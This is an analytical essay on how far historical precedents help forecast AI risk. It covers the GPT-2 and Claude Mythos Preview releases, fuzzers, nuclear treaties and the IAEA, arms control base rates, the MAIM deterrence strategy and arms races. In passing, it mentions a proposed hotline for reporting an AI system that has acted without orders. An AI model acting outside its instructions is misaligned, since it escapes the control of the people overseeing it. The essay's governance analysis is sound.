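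People who cite GPT-2 as a false alarm also choose it because of how it turned out. The staged release of the image generator Stable Diffusion went differently. In 2022 Stability AI offered it as an online service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Clark reports that abuse of synthetic images rose once simple tools of that kind were available.

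The two dangers are so different that a correlation of 0.1 seems more realistic than the 0.3 used in the earlier examples. At that correlation, with the same 20% base rate, one harmless precedent lowers the forecast of serious harm only to 18%.

Marcus could reply that he is comparing companies rather than models. In both 2019 and 2026, a company seeking attention and investment announced that its product was alarmingly powerful, and some of the same people were involved. That motive could plausibly explain both announcements, and outsiders have partly tested this. If Anthropic had simply been exaggerating, independent evaluators should have found an ordinary model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a step up from earlier models. Epoch AI agreed about exploits but had doubts about the model's ability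 to find flaws, which suggests that Anthropic's announcement was more confident than the evidence allowed on that point. Simon Willison, a developer quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was good marketing and that the caution was probably justified anyway.

Brundage's reading is harder to score because it mainly recommends a procedure. The GPT-2 release shows that a company can delay a release, let outsiders study the model and publish what they learn. The release gives little reason to expect the delay to protect anyone, since others had copied the model within six months. For Mythos Preview, a lead of six or seven months would give an operator who updates quarterly about two rounds of fixes, which would be useful only for flaws that maintainers had repaired by then.

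A supporter of withholding could answer that the comparison understates the delay, because replicating GPT-2 cost tens of thousands of dollars and replicating Mythos Preview would cost vastly more. Cost probably does slow small groups, but the October estimate of the open-weight gap suggests that it doesn't slow well-funded laboratories for long.

### How good a guide are fuzzers?

The fuzzer precedent rests on a better mechanism, but it lacks a date and a count of other tools. It also fits some systems much better than others. Browsers and phones update themselves, so a company that finds a flaw first can fix it for nearly everyone within days. Hospitals and water companies often cannot take their systems offline, and some run old software whose makers no longer repair it. For them, a tool that finds more flaws may only produce a longer list of known weaknesses. *Uplifted Attackers, Human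 Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that are slow to defend themselves, points out that defenders have to look for every flaw because an attacker needs only one that they missed.

Anthropic's researchers answer part of this well by pointing out that organizations that maintain essential software got Mythos Preview before the public did, whereas defenders in the 1990s had no such head start with fuzzers. Old programs also contain a limited number of flaws, so a thorough search could permanently remove most of them. This would work best if programmers stopped adding new ones. The researchers also cite a study by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to help people design safer systems but also to produce more software, and more complex software, for them to defend.

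A testable version of the forecast would be that, within 30 days of disclosure, attackers exploit a smaller share of the critical flaws disclosed in 2029 than of those disclosed in 2025. Counting every critical flaw over the same 30-day window avoids the distortion in the averages, and by February 2030 anyone with the records could check the result.

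## Nuclear precedents for AI treaties, deterrence and arms races

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes nuclear history as the main source of models for controlling the most dangerous kinds of AI. Some people want an inspection agency or a treaty like the nuclear ones. Others apply nuclear deterrence theory to AI, or warn that an AI race will end in war.

### Hatz's review of 43 works

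Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two databases of published research, an archive of preprints and the web for English-language works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. She kept those that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly used nuclear history, theory or institutions. She left out works that barely engaged with a nuclear case and works that made no recommendations for AI. That left 43, which she sorted into four problem areas:

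- **The early years of a new technology.** These works study the period from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control. One concludes from Soviet spying on the American bomb project that secrecy would not give an AI laboratory much of a lead.
- **Security and strategy.** These works apply ideas such as deterrence and arms races to rivalry between countries.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Many consider the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a model.
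- **Safety rules within one country.** These works look at how governments license nuclear plants, assign liability for accidents and investigate them.

Critics of the nuclear comparison say that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies develop it, and that software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Hatz replies that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts for describing rivalry, such as deterrence, and shows what is unlikely to work. Hatz adds that it makes radical ideas easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under international control.

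A warning that something won't work is a forecast, unlike a concept or a bold idea, so it needs a cause that applies in both cases. Hatz warns that rivals will reject any AI plan that locks in one country's lead, as the Soviet Union rejected an American plan in 1946. That follows only if the Chinese government has the same motive today. Hatz is right that differences between the cases can also be informative. If inspections worked for uranium partly because it is radioactive, for example, they will probably be harder for computer chips.

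Her selection rules may also make the comparison look more useful than it is, because someone who studied nuclear history and found no lesson for AI would probably have made no recommendations and so would not be among the 43.

### The Baruch Plan and the atomic agency

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control the raw materials for them and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. The proposal became known as the Baruch Plan, after the financier who presented it to the United Nations. The Americans offered to give up their bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs given up first and refused to surrender its veto over the punishment of violators. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

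Two works in Hatz's review explain the failure differently. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, fears about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance.

The IAEA is the more hopeful precedent. Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited it to the US Senate in May 2023. She traces the agency to a 1953 speech by President Eisenhower. Governments set it up in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. She argues that Eisenhower wanted to limit the spread of weapons but also to make nuclear technology respectable and to shape the new world order. The founders chose instruments that states would accept over more foolproof ones.

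The Baruch Plan is evidence about whether rivals will agree to a strong treaty, while the IAEA is evidence about how well a weaker one works once they have agreed to it.

The obstacle to agreement between rivals that Boudreaux and colleagues identified seems to be partly present today. In May 2026 OpenAI backed a global AI body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen (2026) write in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that Beijing already sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. Beijing would have good reason to see an American-led body the same way.

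But the United States had the bomb in 1946 and the Soviet Union did not, whereas American and Chinese AI models are probably only months apart. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, became possible only when both superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that the main AI powers share any such understanding yet.

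Another difference is that world leaders in 1946 had seen what the bomb did to two cities. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that the dangers of future technologies may not be so vivid before governments have to act. Röhrlich finds too simple the usual story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people involved believed they could not stop the spread.

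In the most ambitious current proposal, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call on governments to prohibit work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft agreement as following the nuclear nonproliferation agreements and says that the international community knows how to solve this kind of problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about the politics in the full version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that their plan would be technically sufficient today, but say that the political will for it does not exist. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a co-author of the treaty cites the NPT and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals to show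 that states have done similar things before, but warns listeners not to conclude that this one would be normal or easy. The talk uses precedent reasonably, without predicting whether the treaty will succeed.

### How often arms control works

A base rate for the second question exists, though it depends heavily on what counts as success. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, list 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Indian bans on poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster bombs. They call an attempt successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used, even if some states broke the rules. Grouped by verdict, the attempts look like this:

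| Verdict | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, or generally so | 24 | Weapons of mass destruction in space; biological weapons; blinding lasers |
| Mixed or partial success | 5 | Incendiary weapons; missile exports |
| Short-lived | 3 | Limits on navies between the world wars |
| Collapsed, two of them after success in the Cold War | 3 | Missile defences; intermediate-range missiles |
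| Failed | 6 | Submarine attacks on merchant ships; gas shells before the First World War |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows |

Of the 41 attempts with a known result, 24 (59%) succeeded. The count falls to 15 (37%) if it includes only successes with no reported exceptions or threats, and rises to 35 (85%) if it includes everything that worked partly or for a time. All three figures use the same historical facts and differ only in what counts as success.

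Some verdicts are also out of date. Scharre and Lamberth count the series of American and Russian limits on long-range nuclear weapons as a success. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Five European countries near Russia have left the land-mine treaty since their list appeared.

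The list is also weak evidence about whether states will reach an agreement. Nearly all the entries are rules that somebody adopted, and the Baruch Plan is missing. Scharre and Lamberth say that arms control is the exception and that states usually compete without it. If the list included 40 more proposals that failed in negotiation, the success rate would fall from 59% to 30%.

The choice of reference class matters even more than how the cases are coded. Many of the successes banned things that armies did not much want, such as weapons on the seabed or the moon. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want a limit. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the observation that AI can greatly increase a state's power, which is why states are investing so much in it. A closer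 class for an AI treaty is agreements that limited major weapons the great powers were already building. The list has five of these, covering navies, missile defences, intermediate-range missiles, long-range nuclear weapons, and conventional forces in Europe. All five arrangements lasted for more than a decade, though with gaps in the case of long-range weapons, but none of them limits the great powers today.

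This record therefore supports a forecast that an AI treaty would hold for ten years, but counts against a forecast that it would hold permanently. The difference matters for a ban on superintelligence, because a treaty that collapsed after thirty years would only have postponed the danger. The delay might still be very valuable if researchers used the time well.

Scharre and Lamberth found that agreements last longer when few countries have to comply, the rule is simple, and each side can see what the other is doing. Few countries can currently build the most advanced AI, which helps. But "no AI" is a much vaguer rule than "no gas", and satellites can count missile silos more easily than they can show what a data centre is computing. Scharre and Lamberth expect a general ban on military AI to fail but think narrow limits could work. Several works in Hatz's review propose that inspectors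 monitor chips instead of software, as they do uranium. One warns that chips are harder to detect than uranium, and that publishing a trained model for anyone to copy has no nuclear equivalent.

Better counts may come from efforts like one in April 2026, when about 60 arms-control professionals, researchers and students spent two days applying historical datasets to questions about AI (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026).

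### The treaty meta-analysis

A 2022 meta-analysis by Steven Hoffman (not the Hoffman of the encryption survey described earlier), Mathieu Poirier and others used a stricter test of success, asking whether treaties changed outcomes in the intended direction. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations, Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders. Only 82 reported enough detail to combine, and they covered 53 treaties, Poirier told Nautilus for *Do International Treaties Work?* The researchers converted each result to a common statistical scale and averaged the results by subject.

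Trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effect. The average effects of environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties were not distinguishable from zero. The paper's title states that treaties "have mostly failed to produce their intended effects".

The near-zero average effect can't be compared with Scharre and Lamberth's 59% because it isn't a success rate. The average could be near zero because some treaties worked and others did harm, or because researchers have too little data. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some kinds of treaty lack rigorous studies. The analysis covered only treaties between more than two countries, so it left out the American–Soviet limits on nuclear weapons, the closest precedents for a deal between Washington and Beijing.

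The two sources also treat the NPT differently. By Scharre and Lamberth's rule it is a success, since nine states have nuclear weapons instead of the 25 to 30 many people had expected. The meta-analysis compares a treaty's results with what would have happened without it. Some scholars think the NPT changed little because the states that joined had no serious plans for a bomb anyway, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* Both sides can accept that few states have the bomb while disagreeing about whether the treaty is the reason.

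Outside trade and finance, the only design choice linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This weakens the case for an "IAEA for AI", because inspection is mostly oversight. The IAEA can report a violation, but governments on the UN Security Council decide whether to punish it. However, the finding comes from treaties on many subjects, and monitoring human rights has little in common with inspecting nuclear material. Scharre and Lamberth found that states restrain themselves mainly because they fear that an enemy will retaliate in kind. In arms control, that fear may serve the same purpose as penalties in other treaties.

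Smaller negotiating groups also had better results, which favours a deal between a few AI powers over one negotiated through the whole United Nations.

### The talks of 2026

So far, the United States and China have agreed only to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents. They agreed to this when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the agreement is not arms control because it restrains neither side and has no verification. She compares it with the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were meant to reduce the risk of accidental conflict.

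Experts in a long-running dialogue between the two countries had asked for more. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wanted only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a dedicated military hotline, so that either government could tell the other if an AI system had acted without orders.

The crisis line between China and the United States is a closer precedent for an AI hotline between them than the well-regarded line Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Chinese officials refused to answer the Chinese–American line in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officials will not speak to the Americans until China's leaders have settled on a response, which may take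 days. An AI incident could leave only minutes. Unless that practice changes, the Chinese–American line is the better basis for forecasting.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks that rebuilding the old system of nuclear treaties is unlikely to work with three nuclear rivals instead of two. It is more hopeful about narrow agreements on AI in nuclear systems. In 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

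### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Treaties require rivals to cooperate, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a strategy that begins with threats. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Under MAD, starting a nuclear war is suicidal, so neither side starts one.

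Their argument runs as follows:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence could dominate every other country, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals would therefore see a project that was close to succeeding as a threat to their survival.
3. They could stop it, because the data centres are large and hard to hide and the companies' security is weak.
4. Each country knows this, so it holds back from a bid for dominance.

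The threats escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to bombing data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues also borrow from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their defences so that both stayed vulnerable. They similarly want countries to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer threaten them. Scharre and Lamberth say the treaty worked during the Cold War and collapsed afterwards. The United States left it in 2002.

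### Criticisms and replies

The most systematic criticism is MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a single-author essay in a series that the institute publishes without endorsing. It lists the conditions that deterrence needs. The unwanted action must require crossing a clear red line, and the country making the threat must be able to see when that happens. That country must also be able and willing to carry out the threat. The country under threat must weigh gains against losses, and the threatened harm must outweigh the value of the prize.

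Hendrycks has suggested drawing the red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. The essay objects that that threshold comes very late, and that ordinary progress could approach it in small steps. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals cannot observe each other's progress as reliably as the plan requires. Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* also puts this problem among the first limits of the nuclear analogy, though it finds Cold War writing on deterrence useful in other ways.

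Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can work without exact red lines. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its power grid would bring retaliation, and nobody has taken the grid down. One weakness of the comparison is that a country would notice a blackout but might not notice a rival's research programme. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to react.

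**The size of the threat.** Analysts at the research organization RAND pointed out that a country loses about as much by stopping a project voluntarily as by having a rival sabotage it. Suppose that success would be worth G to a country, that an attack would do it additional harm C beyond the loss of the project, and that s is the chance that the attack happens and succeeds. Trying is worthwhile unless s is greater than G/(G + C). In a nuclear war C is enormous. If it is ten times G, a chance of retaliation of about 9% is enough to deter. For AI the sizes may be reversed. If G is ten times C, sabotage would have to be more than about 91% likely to succeed. Deterring a country that expected its rival to go ahead regardless would take an even stronger threat.

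The evidence on sabotage doesn't suggest anything close to 91%. The MIRI essay notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games the essay's author had taken part in, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. The attackers could raise C by threatening targets unrelated to AI, but then they would be threatening war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would be left.

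Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. They argue that protecting a project would be expensive and would slow it down, and that a country that ignored several warnings would have revealed its intentions. This is a fair reply, but it defends a weaker claim than the original, which was that no country would make the attempt.

A LessWrong post, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubts the parallel with MAD. In an argument with Oscar Delaney, he adds that retaliation would be less reliable than under MAD and that a country might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on identifying the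 attacker, because it works by striking a project before it succeeds. They say a race for superintelligence would create the risk of war that critics blame on MAIM anyway.

### Learning from one Cold War

That reply changes which precedent is relevant. If MAIM is a strategy of striking first, the long peace between nuclear powers is weak evidence for it. Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel with MAD a teaching aid and instead compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In November 2026 Perry World House reported that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to give up the programme through negotiation had so far not succeeded.

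Other attacks of this kind had mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then expanded a secret weapons programme. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. Three famous cases are not enough to establish a base rate, but none of the targets could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, as China or the United States could. Governments would probably be more hesitant to attack a nuclear power's data centres.

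Even the evidence for MAD is thinner than people assume. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have faced each other with nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear war. If the risk of war had been 1% a year, the chance of this would have been 46%, and at 2% a year it would still have been 21%. The yearly risk would have to be about 3.8% for the chance to fall to 5%. The record therefore rules out a very dangerous system but, like the nine clean years at Milford Haven, cannot distinguish a safe one from one that has been moderately lucky.

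In May 2025 India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan, another nuclear power, and the conflict ended within days without nuclear use. This gives some support to nuclear deterrence, but it also shows that nuclear powers sometimes attack each other's territory.

MAIM can be scored as a forecast if its supporters name an event it predicts. One version would be that, within a year of credible evidence that a leading American or Chinese project had automated its research, a rival government would damage the project badly enough to stop work for a month. Covert sabotage might stay secret for decades, so this forecast could appear to fail when it was correct. Secrecy could not explain the failure if a country achieved superintelligence without interference from its rivals.

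### Do arms races lead to war?

Hendrycks and colleagues also refer to the Thucydides Trap, Graham Allison's name for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. Many people argue more simply, from the years before 1914, that arms races end in war, and add that the United States and China are now in one.

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace tested the link between races and war. He took 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and measured how fast both sides' military spending had been growing beforehand. Four years later Paul Diehl repeated the study with different coding and got a very different answer:

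| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 disputes (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 12 disputes (25%) | 10 of 74 disputes (14%) |

Two decisions explain much of the gap. Wallace multiplied the two countries' growth rates, so one country arming very quickly could make a pair count as a race. Diehl required both countries to have raised spending by at least 8% a year over the previous three years. Wallace also counted each pair of countries in a large war separately, which turned the two world wars into many cases, while Diehl combined related disputes. Diehl's choice is better for a forecaster, because pairs of countries fighting in the same world war are little more independent than ten predictions about the same ban.

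In Diehl's figures, wars are still more common after arms races. But if the 13 wars were distributed at random among his 86 disputes, three or more would fall among the 12 that followed arms races about 26% of the time, so his result is consistent with either a moderate effect or no effect. Susan Sample later reanalysed the data and found that mutual build-ups made escalation more likely before 1945 but not in the nuclear age, which looks like a structural break.

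Both studies started from disputes that were already serious, so neither estimates how likely an arms race by itself is to lead to war. They also measured military budgets. According to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that AI competition overall is not an arms race, because most uses of AI are not weapons, though competition in military AI could become one. A forecaster who wanted to apply even Wallace's 82% to AI would have to show that spending on data centres has the same effect as spending on battleships, and that a serious dispute had begun.

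Allison's count of 12 wars in 16 rivalries has similar problems, and he may also have missed some rivalries. Steve Chan's 2020 book on the Thucydides Trap criticized how Allison chose his cases and measured power. The original case is also uncertain, because the historian Donald Kagan argued that Athens was not growing stronger in the years before the war that Thucydides described.

Allison's rivalries also ended differently after 1945. Of the 14 before that date, 12 (86%) ended in war, while neither of the two later ones did. Those two were the Cold War and Germany's growing influence in Europe since the 1990s, when Britain and France were its allies and hardly rivals in the usual sense. A forecaster who starts from 86% and treats the Cold War as one similar precedent with a correlation of 0.3 would put the chance of war between the United States and China at 60%. If she thinks that nuclear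 weapons changed the causes of great-power war, she can learn little from the older cases and has one relevant case left, the Cold War.

The 75% figure also has no time period attached. If Allison's rivalries lasted 50 years on average and the risk was spread evenly, a 75% chance of war would work out to 2.7% a year, or 24% over a decade. The ten-year risk is still frightening, but it is a third of the figure people usually quote.
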